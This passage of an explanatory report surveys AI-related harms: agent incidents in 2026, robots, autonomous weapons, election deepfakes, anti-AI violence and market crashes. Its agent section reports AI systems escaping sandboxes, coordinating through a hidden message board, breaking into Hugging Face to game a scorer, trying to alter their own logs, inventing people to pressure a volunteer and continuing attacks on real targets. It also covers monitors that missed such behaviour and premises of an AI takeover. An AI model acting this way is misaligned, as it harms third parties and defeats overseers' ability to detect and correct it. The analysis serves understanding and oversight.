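A single well-documented incident proves that a behaviour can occur outside staged tests and simulations, which the tests alone can't show. It doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, because that would also require a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 44 cases before July 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. That could be one task in a thousand or one in a billion, depending on how many tasks agents carried out. The catalogue also leaves out any case that nobody noticed or made public.

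### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared file store, and later found a way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds an alert on 27 June to OpenAI's timeline.

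| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 to 8 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the file store, which happens to erase the board; agents soon create another |
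| 10 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it goes public |

About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and used transcripts that the company supplied. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (2026).

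The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. They tried to alter the logs of their own actions for the same reason. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade. Early accounts described the attack as a search for test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any exercise within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026).

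OpenAI blames the incident on several factors. The tests included 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for similar cheating. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

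Since then, OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted internet access. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above that uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

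### Lost control or cheating on a test

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's announcement. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the system delivered the result OpenAI asked for. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

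Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, agrees that the models had not developed malicious goals of their own. But he thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

The later investigations support Hobbhahn. The agents spent nearly all their effort deceiving the scorer, though nobody had asked them to. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then treated the message as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These differences make it hard to describe the group as either obedient or rebellious.

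OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators suggests on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. Under the UN panel's broad definition, the incident was a loss of control because OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents. However, OpenAI stopped them once it understood what they were doing, so its main failure was in detecting their behavior.

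Reward hacking and loss of control are therefore compatible descriptions, since the first explains the agents' behaviour and the second describes the position of the people who were supposed to supervise them. Calling the behaviour cheating is not very reassuring, because a more capable system could do far more damage for an equally trivial reason.

### What other developers found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins it found, each at a different organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

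Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It continued in all four after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. A third model, built for internal research, stopped when it identified its target as real.

Anthropic first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence one piece at a time. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's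 reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between agents. People had ordered an attack on a fictional target and human error had opened the connection, but the models continued despite the warning signs.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. An error by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May but stopped each time, according to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*. These cases share a testing company and a type of mistake, so they are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than the same number of unrelated cases would be. But some cases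 may still be secret. Google had known about the Gemini incidents since July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked in September, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* comes closest to giving a rate for such incidents. In July, AISI ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

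Mythos 5's rate of one in five is high, but the nine runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents used. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

AI agents can use unauthorised methods to do legitimate tasks, even when nobody has told them to hack. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around blocks on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The site held only aggregated data, but the government did not hear about the breach until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes a more ordinary case in which someone's AI assistant booked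 gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

The European Commission is planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings could produce a fuller record than the companies' voluntary reports.

### Injuries from robots and driverless cars

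Robots killed people long before modern AI. In 1979, a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who is usually considered the first person killed by a robot. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Most involved a fixed robot hitting a worker, often during maintenance. In South Korea in 2023, a robot that handled boxes of vegetables crushed a man who was inspecting it, apparently because it misidentified him as a box.

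The causes were faults in the robots or in the safeguards for keeping people away from them. The robots were making their usual movements while a person was in the way. An arm that repeats a programmed motion has no aim that could conflict with its owner's.

Driverless cars make more complicated decisions, but their recorded accidents also point to faults. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but struck her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over as a safety measure, dragging her about 20 feet.

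Unlike most AI agents, driverless cars have a known mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. Researchers at Waymo, another operator, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 56.7 million miles than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo was studying its own cars, and serious crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But the study shows how a technology can cause a horrifying accident and still be safer than what it replaces.

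### Weapons that follow or choose targets

In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

The war in Ukraine offers clearer examples of a more limited kind of autonomy. An operator selects a target, and the drone follows it for the last part of the flight even if jamming cuts the connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Armies therefore have a strong reason to adopt this technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were also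 using groups of drones that coordinated the timing of their strikes, while a person decided whether to attack.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and a captured drone's capabilities don't show how often Russia lets it select its own targets.

In all these cases, a human ordered the attack. Software that chose the wrong person would be at fault, but it would still be serving its owner's purpose. In the best-known story of a drone attacking its operator, which news outlets reported in 2023, a US Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation. The colonel who had told the story then explained that it was a thought experiment.

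### Which takeover premises the cases bear on

The injuries from robots and cars provide almost no evidence about takeover, since the machines were clumsy rather than seeking power. The weapons are relevant to Carlsmith's second premise, that there are strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, because they show armies giving software more control when doing so helps them win battles. They also mean that a system trying to take over might find weapons already connected to software.

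The agent incidents are most relevant to his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. In OpenAI's later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. In Anthropic's replica of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These results suggest that the problem is treatable. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious it was, and one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

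The evidence is much thinner for the fourth premise, that some systems will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence outside a staged experiment, but it lasted only days, was aimed at a test score and caused nowhere near $1 trillion of damage. None of these cases shows an AI system seeking lasting power.

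The fifth premise is that people will fail to correct the problem before they permanently lose power. So far they have corrected it, though slowly. OpenAI took almost eight weeks after first seeing the message board to identify the agents behind the attack, and Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August.

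## What has been observed in elections and public unrest

Elections are the obvious place to look for AI's political effects outside the laboratory. Convincing fake images and voices are now cheap to make, and they were available during two large rounds of elections, the national elections of 2024 and the US midterms of November 2026.

### What researchers counted in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying them. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment, lists 215 incidents of AI use reported in the media across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. At least one incident was reported in 80% of those countries. A University of Girona study of incidents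 from 2023 onwards found malicious use in elections in almost half of the world's countries, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. These counts show that campaigns and propagandists adopted the technology widely, but they don't measure whether it changed any votes.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the 2024 cases it examined had no deceptive purpose, and that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every fake, but the study compares fakes one at a time. Propagandists can also keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past the moderators, as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, points out in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*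 (2026). Doing that by hand would take far more work.

The best-known American fake of 2024 was a phone call in which President Biden's cloned voice spoke to voters. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Nobody repeated this on the same scale. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. But a researcher named Schiff thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties.

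### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) tracks political ads made or altered with AI. The table also includes the project's later totals, as reported in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026).

| Count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
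|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 campaign | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | Over $187 million |

The researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for visual signs of AI. They think their totals are too low because no federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads they had found by September carried none.

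One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another, by the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. He never filmed the video, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Because the posts were real, checking only the words would not have exposed the video as fake.

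NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. El-Sayed and Talarico both won in an election that gave Democrats large federal and state gains, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told NHPR that many of the ads were too absurd to work. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) concludes that AI disinformation again failed to disrupt an election because voters are quite discerning.

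The results fit that view, but they would also fit ads that helped slightly in a bad year for Republicans. A candidate who was going to lose by six points and gained one from his ads would still lose by five. To measure the effect, researchers would need campaigns to show the ads in randomly chosen areas and not in others.

Foreign governments had little visible success either. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles, not from real users. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger posted more than 150,000 times in early October from more than 50 fake accounts, and over 1,000 bots boosted the posts. But it targeted Israeli and French politics as well as American. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations never reach an audience. This weakens the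 theory that swarms of AI accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular, because real people would first have to notice the swarm.

### Influence that leaves no trace

Researchers can count campaign ads because they are public, but chatbot conversations leave no public record. In a survey by a political consultants' foundation, only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five voters planned to use it to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already seen election details in an AI search summary. The Standard reports that groups on the left and right now study how language models describe candidates and which sources the models cite. One left-wing group recommends ways to change those descriptions.

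An effect of this kind could decide a close race without anyone detecting it. Suppose 4 million people vote, one in five asks a chatbot about the race, and a slant in the answers makes 1% of those people switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 8,000 votes and changes the lead by 16,000, enough to decide a race won by 10,000. The change is only 0.4 percentage points, too small to detect in a poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about three points. The 1% is invented, and there is no evidence that any company slanted its answers in 2026. The example shows only that an election without visible problems could still have been affected.

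The most important uses may also become known only later. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* gives the example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which publicly dismissed data-driven methods. People learned only afterwards that it had relied heavily on digital advertising and on voters' social media data from the company Cambridge Analytica.

Votes also can't measure some kinds of harm. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told CBS News that an ad's images can stick in the mind even when viewers know they are fake. An ad that nobody believes could make its audience dislike El-Sayed's supporters more without changing any votes. This is plausible because hostile posts increased this kind of dislike in the experiment with reordered feeds on X, but the election results can't confirm it.

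### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Fakes can also help someone who has been caught on a genuine recording. If voters know that anyone can fabricate a video, a politician can call a real one fake and hope that enough people believe the denial. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend. It grows with public awareness of deepfakes, so warnings about them could increase it.

In 2024, a video spread online in which the British MP Rachael Maskell appeared to call for mass migration to continue. It looked like an AI fake because her lips seemed out of step with her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. Verdict reports that the footage was real but dated from 2015, and that people were passing it off as new. The case shows that real footage can look fabricated, which could help a liar dismiss real evidence as fake. It is not an example of a liar doing so, because Maskell had not denied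 anything.

Fakes mixed with real evidence can cause similar confusion after a violent event. Immigration agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and AI-made images of both killings spread within hours, according to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool*. Mainstream news outlets and at least one US lawmaker circulated a fake that showed Pretti on his knees with a gun to his head. Anyone who wanted to discredit the genuine footage could then point out that news outlets and a lawmaker had believed a fake.

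Saifuddin, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, thinks this slow loss of trust is a bigger threat than changed votes. In a University of California San Diego survey, 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, according to NHPR. But people can worry about deepfakes and still believe real videos. Stronger evidence for the liar's dividend would be finding that politicians who called a real recording fake kept their support, while similar politicians who admitted theirs was real lost it.

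### Jobs and income

AI could also cause discord without deceiving anyone, if it takes people's jobs or income and they become angry. Studies from 2026 disagree about AI's effect on employment.

| Study | What fell | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs, to 19% below that of their peers | No widespread displacement of workers |
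| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, United States | White-collar employment, by about 700,000 since April 2023 | AI is only one possible cause |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people, more so in AI-exposed occupations, since late 2022 | No discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Youth hiring | Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI |

The Canadian result is the hardest to blame on AI, because if employers hire fewer young people even for work that AI can't do, something broader, such as a weak economy, may be responsible. The French and Stanford studies account for this by comparing jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, or young workers with their peers, and still find a gap. The Burning Glass report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. This is weaker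 evidence because the trend might have changed without AI, although the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell.

The studies are easier to reconcile if AI has so far reduced hiring rather than caused layoffs. Burning Glass attributes the gap it found to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs. This may affect unrest. When a factory closes, people across a town share a grievance at the same time and know whom to blame. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications may never find out whether AI played a part, and has no colleagues to organise with.

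There is much less evidence that lost work leads to anger. WilmerHale reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which shows what politicians thought would win votes. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada. According to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), he thinks the prospect of unemployment, combined with technology executives describing upheaval as inevitable, leaves some people feeling isolated and with no recourse but violence. If he is right, the fear of losing work could cause unrest before the losses show up in employment statistics.

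### Votes against data centres

Polls produced very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters in November. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% for the economy. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The first poll let people name only one issue, in their own words, while the second asked about AI directly, and people can consider many things major factors. The two figures are compatible if AI is a secondary concern for many people and the main concern for very few.

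Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Gage reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and that 40 went against the industry. The Cato Institute adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some of the restrictions only required approval or changed zoning rules rather than banning data centres.

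The opposition does not follow party lines. Democrats attacked Republicans over tax breaks for data centres, while a Trump-backed campaign group attacked Democrats for their ties to the same industry. This anger may therefore do little to increase affective polarisation, and could even give supporters of the two parties something to agree on.

### Threats and attacks

A few people have gone beyond voting and protest. In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. A note read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported and many residents opposed because of its water use, energy use and pollution. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento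 anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

On 10 April, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set the gate on fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside. He has pleaded not guilty to charges including two counts of attempted murder. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that he carried a list of AI leaders to kill and a description of AI's threat to humanity.

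Other cases are less clearly about AI. In June, the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. One suspect had been in contact with a group whose grievances included data centres' water use. Two men who carried out a deadly attack on a San Diego mosque in May also objected in their manifesto to AI-generated content, according to tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*. They called themselves ecofascists and chose a mosque, so AI was at most a secondary motive.

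The conflict continued into the autumn. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. In the same month, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026).

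Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies classes the two April attacks as terrorism because the attackers apparently intended to kill and to intimidate a wider public. Neither attack killed anyone. The think tank found no links between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, and describes opposition to AI as mostly peaceful. Veilleux-Lepage also warns against confusing organised opposition with extremism. Abrams worries that the authorities are already doing so, since US law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible security threat. Residents may trust meetings less if they find that the police are watching them for attending.

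There is therefore more evidence that anger at AI itself causes open conflict than that AI-made deception does. This is partly because an attacker may leave a note explaining the motive, while people who have been deceived don't know it. In the clearest cases, the Indianapolis gunman objected to a data centre and the man accused of attacking Altman's home feared for humanity. Neither grievance was about unemployment. Fear of an AI takeover can evidently lead to violence even if a takeover never happens.

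So far, "civil discord" is too strong a term for these events. The ballot measures gave angry residents a peaceful way to win, which is the kind of correcting feedback that Jedlička says the accumulative theories neglect. The shootings, firebombs and threats are political violence, but they involve a handful of people with no known connection to one another. The term would start to fit if attackers began to organise, or if councillors across the country changed their votes for fear of being shot.

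## Market crashes and the AI investment boom

Market crashes are easier to study than riots because exchanges log every order and trade. "Market chaos" covers at least four mechanisms: trading programs can react to one another, a false report can move prices, investors can decide that AI will ruin an industry, and companies can borrow too much to build AI. The effects of the first two can end within minutes, while bad debts can do damage for years.

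### Programs that react to one another

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was written by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary. The disruption began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

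| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Shares are already down on news of Europe's debt crisis, and offers to buy E-minis have shrunk by 55% since morning |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs had bought some of these contracts, sell about 2,000; the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
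| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny and others for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The selling program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though no more buyers wanted to hold the contracts than before. The company sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken it more than five hours.

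In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and all the short-term middlemen together never held more than 6,000. But in the 13 minutes before the pause, longer-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash did not require any of their programs to malfunction. In a 2014 draft, the researchers were more critical, concluding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting ahead of slower traders.

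The falling E-mini then set off a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically, and some staff feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. When firms withdrew, automatic sell orders met almost no bids except placeholders as low as a penny. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

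In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had tried to make other traders expect a fall by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a trick known as spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders that day. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers.

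Before that admission, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found that orders placed as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices, and that the mutual fund's sale in an already nervous market was enough to explain the fall. The CFTC's timeline also weakens the case that he caused it, because his program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steep fall began. His guilty plea establishes that he broke the law, but it doesn't show that the crash would have been avoided without him.

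The selling program followed a simple fixed rule, so the crash shows what automation can do, rather than AI. An AI trader might have stopped selling when it detected that the buyers had gone. But funds that used similar models might still have sold at the same time.

### False reports

On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

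A cruder fake had a larger effect in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post used neither a picture nor AI, but the S&P 500 fell by almost 1% before recovering. In April 2025, a false report that Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs sent shares sharply up until the White House denied it.

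These cases suggest that a fake's apparent source and its importance to investors matter more than how realistic it looks. AI may therefore increase the danger less than the quality of its images suggests, although it makes fakes easier to produce. All three false reports were also easy to check. A forged recording of a bank's chief executive admitting to hidden losses could do more harm, because the bank might need days to disprove it and worried customers could withdraw their money in the meantime.

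### Fear that AI will replace an industry

Investors can also sell because of something AI might really do. In February 2026, shares in software companies fell sharply as investors worried that AI agents would replace the companies' products. Commentators attributed part of that month's falls to an essay in which Citrini Research, an investment research firm, imagined AI replacing so many office workers that the economy slumped.

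Prices can fall a long way in such cases even if profits have not changed. A common formula for the value of a share is:

value = next year's profit per share / (return investors require − expected growth in profits)

A software company that will earn $5 a share next year is worth $125 a share if investors require a 9% return and expect profits to grow by 5% a year. If fear of AI lowers expected growth to 3%, the value drops by a third, to $83.

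It is hard to say how much Citrini's essay affected the market, because it was a scenario and contained no new evidence about any company's sales. Software shares had begun to fall weeks before it appeared, so it can explain only the later declines. It may have made an existing fear more vivid, or commentators may have blamed it because they wanted a simple explanation for a bad day. Comparing the shares of companies named in the essay with those of similar companies it left out would test its effect better than looking at the whole market.

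A fall of this kind is justified if AI really does replace the company's product. Keeping the share price up would then only pass the loss to whoever bought the shares next. Such falls may therefore never be reversed, unlike flash crashes.

### Overinvestment paid for with debt

AI companies could cause a market crash by building more data centres than customers will pay for, even if every AI system worked perfectly. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies were financing AI, what returns they would earn, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

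Later that month, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week before recovering some of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England thinks some hedge funds amplified the swings by cutting their borrowing. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, so its shares are worth five times its own money. If the shares fall by 10%, they are worth $90 million, and the fund has only $10 million left after subtracting its loans. To get back to five times, it must sell $40 million of shares and repay loans with the proceeds, which pushes prices down further.

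Major stock indices fell by only about 4% to 6% over three months, and Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that effects on other markets have been limited so far. The Bank of England warned that a worse shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

The Bank of England is worried partly because AI companies now borrow so much. It expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This is more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

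Other obligations don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts. For example, a separate company might borrow to build a data centre while a hyperscaler guarantees its rent, so the hyperscaler has to pay if the project fails. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. The European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments alone, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two central banks are evidently counting different things, which illustrates how hard these obligations are to measure. Neither figure is a forecast of losses, since companies will meet many of these obligations from ordinary income.

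The two crashes that the ECB cites as parallels had different consequences. Most of the losses fell on shareholders when internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000. In 2007 and 2008, American home loans went bad and the losses fell on lenders, and banks cut off credit even to borrowers who had nothing to do with housing. As AI companies rely more on debt, a collapse would look more like the home loan crisis.

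High share prices don't prove that there is a bubble. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed part of the rise in share prices to good earnings news and found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought AI borrowing might become large enough to push up interest rates worldwide.

The estimated damage is serious but not catastrophic. In July, the Bank calculated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce the UK's GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). By comparison, the UK economy shrank by about 6% in the recession that began in 2008. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes euro area banks' direct exposure to AI assets as small, though losses could reach them through the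 investment funds they deal with.

On the day of its November warning, the Bank of England also announced measures to lower UK banks' capital requirements, which would free about £100 billion for lending. It evidently does not expect an AI crash to bring down those banks. But capital absorbs losses, so the banks would be less protected if that judgment is wrong.

### How circular financing spreads a loss

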